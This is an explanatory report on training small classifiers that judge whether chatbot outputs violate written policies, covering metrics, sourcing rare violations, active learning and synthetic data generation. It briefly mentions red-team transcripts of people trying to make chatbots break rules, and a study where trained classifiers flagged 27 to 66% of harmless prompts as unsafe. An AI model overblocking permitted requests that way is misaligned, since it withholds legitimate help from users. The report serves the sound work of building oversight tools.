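# Training small classifiers to judge compliance with written policies: data sources and labelling pitfalls

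## What is a policy classifier, and why train a small one?

A policy classifier is a language model that labels text written by an AI system as violating or complying with a written policy. The policy states in ordinary language which outputs the system's operator forbids and which it allows. Operators run these classifiers on answers before users see them, to block violations, or later on stored conversations, to pick out the few that a human reviewer should read. Many papers call them guard models or guardrails. A small classifier has under about 15 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and can run on a single graphics processor. Its quality depends mostly on the labelled examples in its training data.

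Take a short policy for a general-purpose chatbot:

> Never give individual medical advice. Do not tell a particular person what condition they have, or what treatment or dose to take. General health information and suggestions to see a clinician are allowed.

Suppose a user writes that they take blood pressure tablets and have had a headache for three days. The answer "That is a tension headache, so take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours" clearly violates the policy, since it gives this person a diagnosis and a dose. "Headaches have many causes, including tension and dehydration, and a pharmacist can check which painkillers suit your tablets" clearly complies. "People on blood pressure tablets usually do better with paracetamol than with ibuprofen" is harder to label. It is worded as general information about a group, but the user belongs to that group, asked about their own headache,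 and will probably act on the answer. The policy doesn't settle the matter, so two careful people could label the answer differently, and the classifier will learn to reproduce whichever label goes into the training data.

### From labelled examples to a verdict

Developers usually make a classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on labelled texts. For each text, the model outputs a probability that the text is violating. A loss function measures how far that probability is from the label (1 for violating, 0 for compliant), and the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over thousands of examples, the model learns to separate the two classes. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are right, so it adjusts the parameters to fit wrong labels in the same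 way as right ones.

The probability can come from a new final layer, called a classification head, or from the model's ordinary prediction of the next word. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter classifier that works in the latter way. The prompt contains a yes/no question followed by the text to be judged, and the score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two words. The operator flags every text that scores above some threshold. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) states the whole task in this form: estimate the probability that content C violates policy P, then set the threshold on separate validation examples to suit the operator's tolerance for each kind of mistake.

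Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes each large weight matrix W in the model, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their scaled product BA to W. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train about 8 million adapter parameters on 400-million-parameter models. On the model that reads text in both directions, LoRA matched full fine-tuning once they had tuned the learning rate for each method with the same search.

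### Fixed policy, or policy as input

Some classifiers learn one policy and never see its text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this the traditional approach, in which the classifier has to infer the policy from what the violating examples share and how they differ from the compliant ones. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a classifier of the same name that returns 14 scores, one for each harm category in its developers' policy, without reading a policy or writing any text. The drawback of this approach is that the classifier can't adapt to a policy change without retraining. If the operator of the medical chatbot decides to allow standard doses of over-the-counter painkillers, someone has to correct the labels that are now wrong and train the classifier again.

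Other classifiers take the policy as part of their input, next to the text. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) fits a LoRA adapter to a 9-billion-parameter Google model so that it accepts any policy plus a text and answers with a single token, 0 or 1. Shieldstral takes a single question instead of a full policy, such as whether the content promotes violence. With this design, an operator can change the verdicts at once by editing a sentence, provided the classifier follows the text it receives, which is not guaranteed. The design also needs more varied training data, because a model trained on only one policy can ignore the policy text without losing accuracy. *CoPE* therefore trains on identical texts with opposite labels under different policies.

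### How to score a classifier, and a pair of labellers

Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 violations. A classifier flags 60 outputs, and 40 of those really are violations.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violating: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of violating texts that the classifier flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of compliant texts that it flags: 20 of 950, or 2.1%.
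- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which gives 73% here.

Accuracy would be 97%, but a classifier that flags nothing would get 95%. Violations are rare in real use, so an operator learns very little from accuracy.

F1 is better but can also mislead, because it depends on the threshold and doesn't show which kind of mistake dominates. In Chakrabarti and colleagues' harassment test, the general model GPT-4o had an F1 of 30%, with 100% precision and 17% recall. It raised no false alarms but missed five violations in six. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result is useful here only to illustrate the arithmetic. An operator who can tolerate only so many false alarms needs to know recall at a fixed false positive rate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares a 395-million-parameter fixed-label classifier with a guard model that writes out its reasoning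 before each verdict. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 82.9% for the classifier and 82.1% for the 1-billion-parameter version of the reasoning guard. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the classifier caught 44.8% of violations and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

Cohen's kappa measures something else, the agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people each mark 50 of 1,000 texts as violating, and 30 of those texts are the same. Each has then marked 20 texts that the other passed, and both passed the remaining 930. They agree on 960 texts, so raw agreement is 96%. But two people who each marked 5% of the texts at random would agree most of the time as well: on a violating label with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and on a compliant label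 with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or 0.905 in total. Kappa is the observed excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58.

The lower figure is less misleading. If we treated one person's labels as correct and the other's as a classifier's predictions, those predictions would score 60% on precision, recall and F1.

### The alternative of prompting a large model

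Instead of training a classifier, an operator could paste the policy and the text into the prompt of a large general model and ask for a verdict. Few methods make the policy easier to change, because the operator only has to edit the prompt. A better-written policy also improves the results directly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that adding detailed rules to the prompt raised F1 for every model tested on social media posts. The longer prompts cost more, with one pass over the benchmark costing from $17 to $63 on a commercial GPT model.

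The clearest advantage of small classifiers is that they take less computing power and money to run. Ovalle and colleagues counted about 10 trillion arithmetic operations per item for Iris Content Guard and 140 trillion for a prompted Qwen3.8-27B, an open general model that wrote an average of 766 tokens (word fragments) per verdict. Iris uses only 3.2 billion of its 28.7 billion parameters on any given token, though it still needs the memory of a large model. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026), a model fine-tuned with LoRA on 188 financial-service transcripts gives pass/fail compliance verdicts and runs on one rented processor for $134 a day. That price stays the same until the processor reaches capacity, whereas the bill for calls to a commercial model grows with every text. OpenAI reports that reasoning about safety policies has taken up to 16%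 of total compute in some of its launches. For some kinds of content, it first runs small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall and sends only what they flag to the reasoning model.

Small classifiers also tend to answer faster. CoPE takes under 200 milliseconds. *BELLS-O* (2026) found that the leading specialised classifiers took under 250 milliseconds on user inputs, while gpt-oss-120b, a general open model from OpenAI, took 724 milliseconds and was about equally accurate. A better server setup might narrow that gap. The extra half second matters when a user is waiting for the answer, but hardly at all when the operator reviews logs overnight.

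Accuracy is the contested part. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters that take a policy as input and reason about it before answering. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each test text came with several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, then one of OpenAI's leading general models. This scoring method gives low figures even for fairly accurate models. OpenAI did not give the number of policies, but a model that judged each of seven independent policies correctly 90% of the time would get all seven right only 48% of the time. Before their extra training on policy labelling, the two models scored 32.5% and 32.1%,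 so the training raised the scores more than the larger size did. The test was OpenAI's own, though, and gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher on ToxicChat, a public set of user queries.

OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working directly from the policy.

### Have newer models changed the comparison?

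*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long, complicated policies. It includes 1,000 conversations, with policies written for them that average 16 to 33 rules, and asks models to name the rules that each conversation broke. The policies come at three levels of difficulty: independent rules, rules with exceptions and conditions, and rules in an invented vocabulary that no model could have seen in training. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which a model named every violated rule and no others.

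| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B, one rule at a time | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |

With the whole policy in the prompt, the 2025 result reverses and the newer general model wins easily. When the models are given one rule at a time, the gap nearly closes on independent rules and shrinks considerably on the others. That method needs a separate call for every rule, and someone must first work out which parts of the policy bear on each rule, as Zhang and colleagues had already done. FlexGuard, the only model in the table that this report counts as small, stays far behind throughout.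 A small model is still a poor substitute for a large one when it must apply unfamiliar rules directly from the policy text.

Training a small model on the task itself can greatly improve its accuracy. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on 1,400 synthetic examples from airline customer service to identify, for every turn of a conversation, which business guideline applied and whether the agent had broken it. Before fine-tuning, the model got fewer than 2% of conversations entirely right. Afterwards it got 51.5% right for airlines, against 47.3% for GPT-5 and 49.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It also beat GPT-5 in healthcare and insurance, which it had not trained on, but Gemini 3 Pro beat it there by about 11 and 12 points respectively. The test conversations came from the same generating procedure as the training data, which must have helped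 the tuned model by an unknown amount.

The result for Iris Content Guard also calls for caution, because Ovalle and colleagues made the test set themselves. They report that Iris scored an F1 of 89.0% on AI responses, compared with 81.3% for the best prompted general model, GLM-5.3-Flash. With false positives capped at 5%, Iris caught 93.2% of harmful responses and GLM caught 48.3%. On public collections of user requests, the two tied at about 94% after the removal of items whose labels clashed with the Iris policy. The comparison covered only open models, so it excludes the strongest commercial ones. Still, matching GLM with a tenth of the compute is a good argument for training a small classifier when the policy is stable and the volume is high.

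This argument is weaker when the texts don't resemble the training data. Alderete and colleagues trained their 400-million-parameter models on about 29,000 labelled user prompts, and all of them beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on held-out prompts from the same collection. But on harmless prompts that sound harmful, the trained models flagged 27 to 66% as unsafe, while the prompted model flagged 2 to 3%. The study tested prompts rather than outputs, but a chatbot's answer can be misleading in the same way. For example, a sentence explaining what "400 mg" on a packet means resembles medical advice but isn't. The trained models may have flagged too many harmless prompts partly because their training data included 5,000 refusal examples, which repeated 3,363 unsafe prompts already in the data and raised the unsafe share to 59%, compared with 53% in the test set.

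## Where do real violations come from, and which are worth labelling?

The most relevant training examples are answers that the operator's own chatbot has already given to real users. But violations of most policies are so rare that paying people to label a random sample large enough to contain a useful number of them would be far too expensive.

### How rare violations are

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described the moderation system OpenAI was running in 2022. Of the user prompts they sampled, 0.04% concerned self-harm. At that rate, reviewers would have to label about 2.5 million random prompts to find 1,000 about self-harm. The figure is old, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts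 or intent.

Violating outputs are rarer than worrying prompts because a chatbot usually handles such prompts acceptably. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a large model to grade ChatGPT answers from ordinary use. Of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, about 110 contained forbidden sexual content, 63 contained harassment and 3.7 broke the rules on self-harm. Finding 1,000 of those self-harm violations by random sampling would take about 27 million labels. Rates also change between model versions, so an estimate of prevalence soon goes out of date. Hateful answers rose from 11 per 100,000 under GPT-5 to 38 under GPT-5.1, fell to 18 under GPT-5.2 and rose to 39 under GPT-5.4.

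Rarity spoils the labels as well. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through the arithmetic for Pinterest. If θ is the true prevalence, r the labeller's recall and f the labeller's false positive rate, the share of texts that end up with a violating label is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

When the violation rate θ and the labeller's false-positive rate f are both 0.1%, about half of the texts labelled violating are compliant. At the self-harm rate that Williams and colleagues measured, the same labeller would wrongly label about 27 compliant texts as violating for every real violation it labelled.

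Random traffic is still a good source of compliant examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers used random user traffic as harmless training data for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. They then tested on traffic from a different Google product to see whether the probes flagged ordinary use. An operator can label such traffic compliant without reading it and make few mistakes. For example, at GPT-5.4's harassment rate, 50,000 random answers would include about 32 violations. But hardly any of the compliant answers resemble a violation, so they teach the classifier little about the boundary between what the policy allows and what it prohibits.

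### Finding the first violations

Even a crude classifier greatly reduces the work of searching the logs, but the operator needs some violations to train it. A keyword search finds some quickly, but for the medical policy, searching for "mg" would turn up many forbidden doses and hardly any forbidden diagnoses. Other gaps are less obvious. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) give the example of searching for news about contraception with the term "birth control", which favours articles with a Catholic perspective even though it looks precise.

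User complaints are another source of violations, but an incomplete one. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, and they note that some people don't report content they went looking for. Similarly, a user who wanted a dose from the medical chatbot is unlikely to complain about getting one.

Red-team transcripts, which record people deliberately trying to make a chatbot break its rules, contain far more violations than ordinary traffic. *GuardNet* (2026), a detector of attacks on chatbots, was trained partly on human red-team dialogues. But a collection built around known failures can miss what goes wrong in ordinary use. The best evidence comes from a similar kind of data, OpenAI's sets of real prompts that had made its models misbehave before. GPT-5.4 gave violating answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, more than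 300 times its harassment rate in ordinary traffic. It gave none on the prompts about extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, yet Williams and colleagues found 4.6 and 11.4 such violations, respectively, per 100,000 ordinary answers. Those prompts no longer exposed failures that users were still meeting. Red-team transcripts probably go out of date in the same way, so an operator who trains on them should expect whole kinds of violation to be missing.

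Public datasets are free and come with labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses four of them: BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and two versions of AEGIS. BeaverTails sorts harm into 14 categories, AEGIS into 13 and PKU-SafeRLHF into 19. An operator's policy will match none of these lists exactly, so some labels will be wrong under that policy. Only 43% of the pairs of text and rule that the study took from AEGIS 2.0 have human labels. A jury of language models labelled another 31%, and the remaining 26% are synthetic refusals. *CourtGuard* (2026) also lists plain labelling errors in BeaverTails. *GuardNet* notes that many datasets forbid commercial use and that a language model may have seen public test sets during its original training.

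OpenAI's early system shows how poorly a classifier trained on public data can perform on production traffic. Markov and colleagues scored their classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and has a maximum of 1. On production traffic, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086, but adding a further 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.621. The production texts were usually much longer than the public ones. The classifier also gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets from academic datasets. Markov and colleagues recommend public data for a rough first classifier but warn that it can hurt performance once enough production labels are available.

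An operator that has no logs yet can use real prompts from elsewhere and generate new answers to them. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. To predict misbehaviour rates, Williams and colleagues had newer models write the final answer in 100,000 of these conversations. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent production prompts. An operator could use the same method to collect its own chatbot's answers to requests that real people made. Violations would be as rare among these answers as in ordinary traffic, so the operator would still have to choose which answers to label.

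### Choosing texts with an early classifier

In active learning, developers train a classifier on the labels they have, use it to help choose the next texts for people to label, add the new labels, and train again.

The classifier in Markov and colleagues' paper is long obsolete, but their selection procedure is simple and still worth knowing. In each round they drew a large random pool of production texts, masked personal information, and scored everything with their latest classifier. They then took three samples from the pool in parallel:

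- a purely random sample;
- a random sample of the texts that scored above a threshold in some category;
- the texts the classifier was least certain about, with scores closest to 0.5.

Finally, they merged the samples and weighted each metadata group in proportion to the square root of its size. A group with 100 times as many texts as another therefore got only 10 times the weight, which kept the largest groups from crowding out the rest.

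The test of the procedure began with 6,000 public examples and ran for three rounds. Each round scored 500,000 production texts and sent about 2,000 for labelling. A parallel run chose its texts at random. About 40% of the actively chosen texts violated at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Depending on the category, active selection found between 10 times (sexual content involving minors) and 22 times (hateful threats) as many violations as random selection.

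That highest figure is uncertain because only 0.03% of the randomly chosen texts were hateful threats. That is about two texts if the percentage covers all three rounds, so one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio a lot. The size of the improvement is still credible, because all eight categories improved at least tenfold. The paper also reports up to ten times better classifier performance on rare categories. The score can't exceed 1, so a classifier that improved tenfold must have started at 0.1 or less, which means it went from nearly useless to usable.

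### What each sample leaves out

Texts that the classifier scores highly resemble violations it already recognises. Labelling them adds violations quickly and exposes false alarms, which make useful compliant examples. But it misses any kind of violation that the classifier scores near zero.

Labelling the texts the classifier is uncertain about may not fill that gap, because classifiers often give confident scores to kinds of text that were missing from their training data. If the first violations for the medical policy all contained doses, the classifier may give a diagnosis without a dose a score of 0.02, and a search for texts scoring around 0.5 will never find it.

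Silcock and Löwe trained a small classifier to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of their roughly 40,000 social media comments. In one setting, all 50 of the initial hateful examples targeted Muslims. Each method they compared then chose 1,000 more comments to label, and they measured recall on hate speech against other religious groups. Averaged over 25 runs, recall was 17% with random selection and 2% with uncertainty sampling, which picks the comments the classifier is least sure about. Uncertainty sampling did worse because it kept choosing comments similar to the initial examples.

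The best method, discriminative active learning, reached 55%. It trains a second model to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then selects the texts least like those already labelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it found, 94 targeted groups missing from the initial set. The advantage barely showed in F1, which was 16% for this method and 13% for random sampling. Neither figure was significantly below the highest F1 of any method, 18%. Precision stayed below 20% for every method, so none of these classifiers would be fit for use.

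The same bias did little damage on an easier dataset of news articles. Every active learning method, including uncertainty sampling, recovered 86 to 91% of the missing subgroup, compared with 56% for random sampling. Two datasets are too few to show which policies will behave like the news task and which like the hate speech task. Rare, loosely defined violations seem closer to the hate speech task, and most chatbot policies cover some violations of this kind.

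Methods that look for variety can also require a lot of computation. *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* (2025) compares ways of finding illegal advertisements. Its learned sampling strategy beat keyword search and random sampling by a wide margin, with F1 scores of 85 to 94% for small leather products. Another method, which measured the distance between every pair of texts, had not finished after 72 hours.

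Texts near the boundary are harder for people too. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), trained experts disagreed on 24% of images selected as contentious, compared with 17% of images from ordinary curation. An operator who labels mostly uncertain cases therefore needs more reviewers per case or has to accept more doubtful labels. It may make sense to label these cases later. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), which sorted comments on LGBTQ+ news into four classes, started with 900 comments that its model had confidently placed in its two weakest classes, and moved on to comments near the boundary only after the model had improved.

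The random sample finds few violations, but it is the only one of OpenAI's three samples that doesn't depend on the classifier's scores. It can also be used to estimate the share of violations the other two miss. Suppose an early classifier scores 100,000 answers and gives 1,000 of them a high score. Reviewers label half of the high-scoring answers and a random 1% of the other 99,000. They find 200 violations among the 500 high-scoring answers and 2 among the 990 others. The raw share of violations is 202 in 1,490, or 13.6%, which greatly overstates prevalence. Each high-scoring violation represents 2 answers and each low-scoring one represents 100, so the corrected estimate is 400 + 200 = 600 violations, or 0.6%. The estimate is rough because a third of it comes from just two low-scoring violations, but without the random sample reviewers would not have found any low-scoring violations.

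Dobi and colleagues do this continuously at Pinterest. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by (s + ε), where s is a risk score from an existing model and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance. Dividing each sampled item's contribution by its selection probability removes the bias from the estimate. In an operator's logs, only one user sees each answer, so the weight is just s + ε. The correction works only if the operator records every selection probability at the time of sampling.

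### Google's advertising study

Active learning can also start with a prompted model, so it needs no labelled starting set. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe such a procedure for Google's advertisements, fewer than 1% of which are clickbait.

1. A general language model gets a description of the forbidden content and labels a large set of advertisements. Many of these labels are wrong.
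2. A program groups the advertisements labelled clickbait into clusters of similar texts, and does the same separately for those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the program finds pairs of advertisements that lie very close together but have opposite labels. If there are too many for the review budget, it favours pairs that cover more of the data.
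4. Human experts label these pairs. A random part of their labels goes into training and the rest into evaluation.
5. The newly trained model replaces the old one and the process starts again. It stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it no longer improves.

The study compared this procedure with ordinary training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. It used two small Gemini models (1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters) and two tasks, one harder than the other. The curated training sets held about 250 to 450 expert labels. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each model and the experts.

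| Task | Model size | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved considerably, while the smaller one barely improved but still needed far fewer labels, matching the result of 100,000 crowd labels with a few hundred. Krause and Chang don't explain why model size mattered so much, and it is hard to guess the threshold from only two sizes. All the models levelled off well below the experts' agreement with one another, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

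It isn't clear what caused the improvement, because at least three things changed at once. Experts replaced crowd workers, whose labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 and 0.41. Confusable pairs replaced ordinary advertisements, and the share of violating examples rose from about 5% to about 40%. To separate these effects, Google would have needed further runs, such as one with 450 expert labels on randomly chosen advertisements and another with crowd labels on the confusable pairs. Krause and Chang say that in their experience expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts agree with a kappa above 0.8. That suggests label quality matters a great deal, but they don't report the experiments that support this claim.

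The evaluation set came from the same selection of confusable advertisements as the curated training data, so it probably favoured the models trained on that data. The kappas measure how well the models handled hard cases and may be a poor guide to how they would handle ordinary advertisements.

These experiments cut the number of labels from 100,000 to between 250 and 450, a reduction of about 220 to 400 times. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers instead to larger models in Google's production systems, for which the post gives no details.

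### A classifier trained on 219 examples

PayPal's compliance checker, described in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing*, had an even smaller training set than Google's. Its developers took 209 transcripts from an automated debt-collection agent, removed 10 damaged ones and added 20 synthetic violations, for a total of 219. In the synthetic transcripts, the agent comes close to the required disclosure but gets the words wrong, for instance by calling itself "an automated Collections agent". The fine-tuned model fills in 18 fields per transcript, and fixed rules then correct some of them. Overall accuracy on 53 new production transcripts was 83%.

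The system would have had the same perfect score on the disclosure field without the 20 synthetic violations, although the paper credits them for it. One of the fixed rules searches the transcript for the exact disclosure phrase and always overrides the model's answer.

On the field that records whether the agent classified the outcome of the call correctly, the model answered "pass" for all 53 transcripts. Five of them should have failed, so its accuracy was 91% and its recall on violations was zero. The developers blame the training data, in which 67% of the transcripts were correct on this field. But about a third were not, so the model was probably trained on dozens of failures and still never predicted one.

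## How are synthetic examples generated from a written policy?

If the logs hold too few violations, an operator can have a language model write some. The model can work from the policy text alone, so the operator can do this even before the chatbot has users. Most projects split the policy into rules, choose a situation and a style for each example, request a label, write the text and then remove duplicates.

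### One rule, step by step

The medical policy has three rules, which prohibit naming a condition, a treatment or a dose. A generator that receives all three at once may write mostly examples that name a condition and hardly any that name a dose. An operator who splits the policy first can set a quota of examples for each rule.

Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, present IBM's format for writing down such a rule. Its core is a list of what a reply cannot contain and a list of what it may contain. For the dose rule, the lists could be:

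- Cannot contain: an amount or frequency of a medicine for this user; a change to a dose the user already takes.
- May contain: what a medicine is for; what the wording on a packet means; a suggestion to ask a pharmacist.

Writing the lists exposes questions that the original sentence left open, such as whether "skip tonight's tablet" counts as a dose. Cleaning up the rules before generating examples also helps. In IBM's trial, five reviewers and an approver cut 102 draft policies to 80, partly because many overlapped. Generating from overlapping drafts would have given some rules twice as many examples as others.

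The next step is to vary the situation and the style. The user might be a runner with a sore knee, the parent of a feverish toddler or someone who missed a tablet. The answer might be chatty or clinical, and it might give the dose at the start or the end. With five options for each of five such attributes, a program can choose from 3,125 combinations. Suppose it chooses the parent, a chatty tone and a dose at the end.

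The operator then requests a label by telling the generator whether the answer should violate the rule or comply with it. The finished text may not match the requested label. Some projects specify more than the label. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) specifies one of four scenarios, in which the user either behaves normally or tries to trick the chatbot, and the chatbot either follows the rule or breaks it. It sometimes requests a response that follows part of the rule but still violates it.

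The generator then writes the text. A violating answer to the parent might read: "Poor thing! Keep her cool and offer small sips of water. At her weight, 5 ml of the infant syrup should bring the fever down." A compliant answer could open the same way but end by referring the parent to the chart on the box. The generator usually has to write the user's message too, because an answer like "5 ml should do it" can't be understood without the question.

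Removing duplicates is the crudest step. IBM's software does this with ROUGE, a family of scores that measure word overlap. One common version finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, then compares its length with the length of each text. "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours" and "Take 500 mg of paracetamol every four hours" share five of their eight words, so they score 0.63. "Two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets, four times a day" gives the same advice as the first sentence but scores only 0.24 against it. A filter of this kind therefore misses repeated ideas that are worded differently. IBM's sample configuration sets the threshold at 1.0, the highest possible score, which would apparently remove only texts with identical wording.

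### OpenAI's templates of 2022

Markov and colleagues used an early version of this process in their moderation work. To get their first self-harm examples, they wrote a prompt template and had a program fill its slots at random. One prompt to GPT-3 specified the kind of self-harm, a friend as the narrator, a young teenager, an event last week and an online forum post with some writing errors. It also required a random word, "camera", and banned the phrase "self-harm". The random word makes the story less predictable, and the ban presumably keeps the classifier from learning to rely on the category's name.

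People labelled these texts before they were used for training. When a subcategory still had too few violations after several rounds of active learning, the developers put existing violations into the prompt as examples to imitate, and had the new texts labelled too. They report a "nontrivial" improvement but give no figure for this step.

Markov and colleagues also generated twice as many texts as their existing training set contained and used the requested labels without checking them, which made the classifier worse. Earlier studies had found such data helpful, but mostly where researchers had only a handful of real labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that the noise did more harm in their case because their existing data was already good. GPT-3 followed instructions far less reliably than current models do, so the share of wrong labels should be lower today, though not zero.

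### Generating from both halves of the policy

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its training data on a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. In Anthropic's example about chemical weapons, forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry are among the things permitted.

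A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to be useful but not to avoid harm, writes user requests that cover every category on both lists. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals, and a final stage paraphrases and translates the data to create more examples. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless questions and answers, which it collected from contractors rather than from its users' conversations.

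Examples generated from the permitted list improve the classifier even when this pool is included. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on the pool with and without those examples. Including them raised robustness, the classifiers' success at stopping attempts to extract forbidden content, by over 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful ones because they allow a lower threshold. A classifier for the medical policy that has seen only forbidden doses and small talk may give a high score to any answer containing "mg", including a permitted explanation of a packet. The operator then has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms tolerable, and real violations with middling scores get through.

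Anthropic's researchers also sorted the permitted categories into three groups (harmless chemistry, harmless content on other subjects, and harmful content on other subjects) and retrained the classifiers without each group in turn. Leaving out any group worsened performance, especially for the classifier that judges outputs. The third group is easy to forget. For the medical policy, it would include insults or tips for shoplifting, which the chatbot shouldn't produce but this policy doesn't cover. Without such examples, the classifier may learn to flag all harmful content instead of only what the policy prohibits.

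The list can be incomplete at first. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found harmless topics that an earlier classifier had flagged too often, added them to the permitted half and retrained, which reduced false alarms. If the medical chatbot's classifier keeps flagging explanations of blood test results, the operator could add "what a test measures" as a permitted category, have the generator write a few hundred examples of it, and retrain.

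### From 5,000 rules to 40,000 policies

Anthropic's constitution describes one fixed policy. A classifier that takes the policy as input needs training on many policies, so Hoover and colleagues built a dataset called DynaBench.

The researchers started with about 500 handwritten rules. To vary them, they gave the writers 25 topics, such as tone, returns and age appropriateness, and a list of 204 industries. They then used three commercial models to expand the 500 rules to 5,000 and removed ambiguous ones by hand. The final rules range from "Do not discuss religion" to an instruction to call the sales team if a customer has a budget over $90,000, and many have nothing to do with safety in the usual sense.

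A program combines these rules into policies. Most policies have a few rules, but some have dozens. A language model rewords the rules to avoid repeating the same sentences, which brings the total to 40,000 distinct policies. For each conversation, the program also generates a company with an industry and a location, and a user with an age, a job, hobbies and a personality. Small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, then write the dialogue.

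In one finished example, the rule requires the chatbot to warn anyone who mentions international travel that standard plans usually don't cover medical care abroad. A user announces a backpacking trip through Europe and asks about travel insurance. The chatbot responds warmly and recommends partner companies but never gives the warning, so the example is labelled "fail". This kind of violation is useful because nothing in the answer looks bad, so a classifier can find the fault only by comparing the answer with the rule.

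GPT-4o, a larger model, labels each dialogue by judging it against one rule at a time. A program then combines the verdicts and marks the dialogue as violating if any rule is broken. GPT-4o was more accurate on single rules than on whole policies, much as gpt-oss-safeguard was in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The classifier is given the whole policy at once during training, so it can learn a task that GPT-4o could not do reliably in one step.

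The weakness of this method is that small errors add up. Suppose the labelling model wrongly flags a violation in 1% of its single-rule checks, and these errors are independent. A fully compliant dialogue would then be mislabelled under a ten-rule policy with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Long policies would therefore have noisier labels than short ones.

The labelling prompt also covers how to label a dialogue when facts are missing. One of its examples pairs a rule about enterprise customers with a two-line dialogue that has no information about what kind of customer the user is. The correct answer is "not violated", with an ambiguity score of 10 out of 10. This default is sensible, but it is a policy decision that every classifier trained on the data will learn.

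The developers checked the labels in two stages. Before generating the full set, they ran four pilot rounds. In each round they compared 40 labels with human judgments, and they improved the prompt and dropped ambiguous policies until agreement reached 90%. With only 40 examples, that figure is imprecise, since 36 matches out of 40 are consistent with a true agreement rate of about 77% to 96%.

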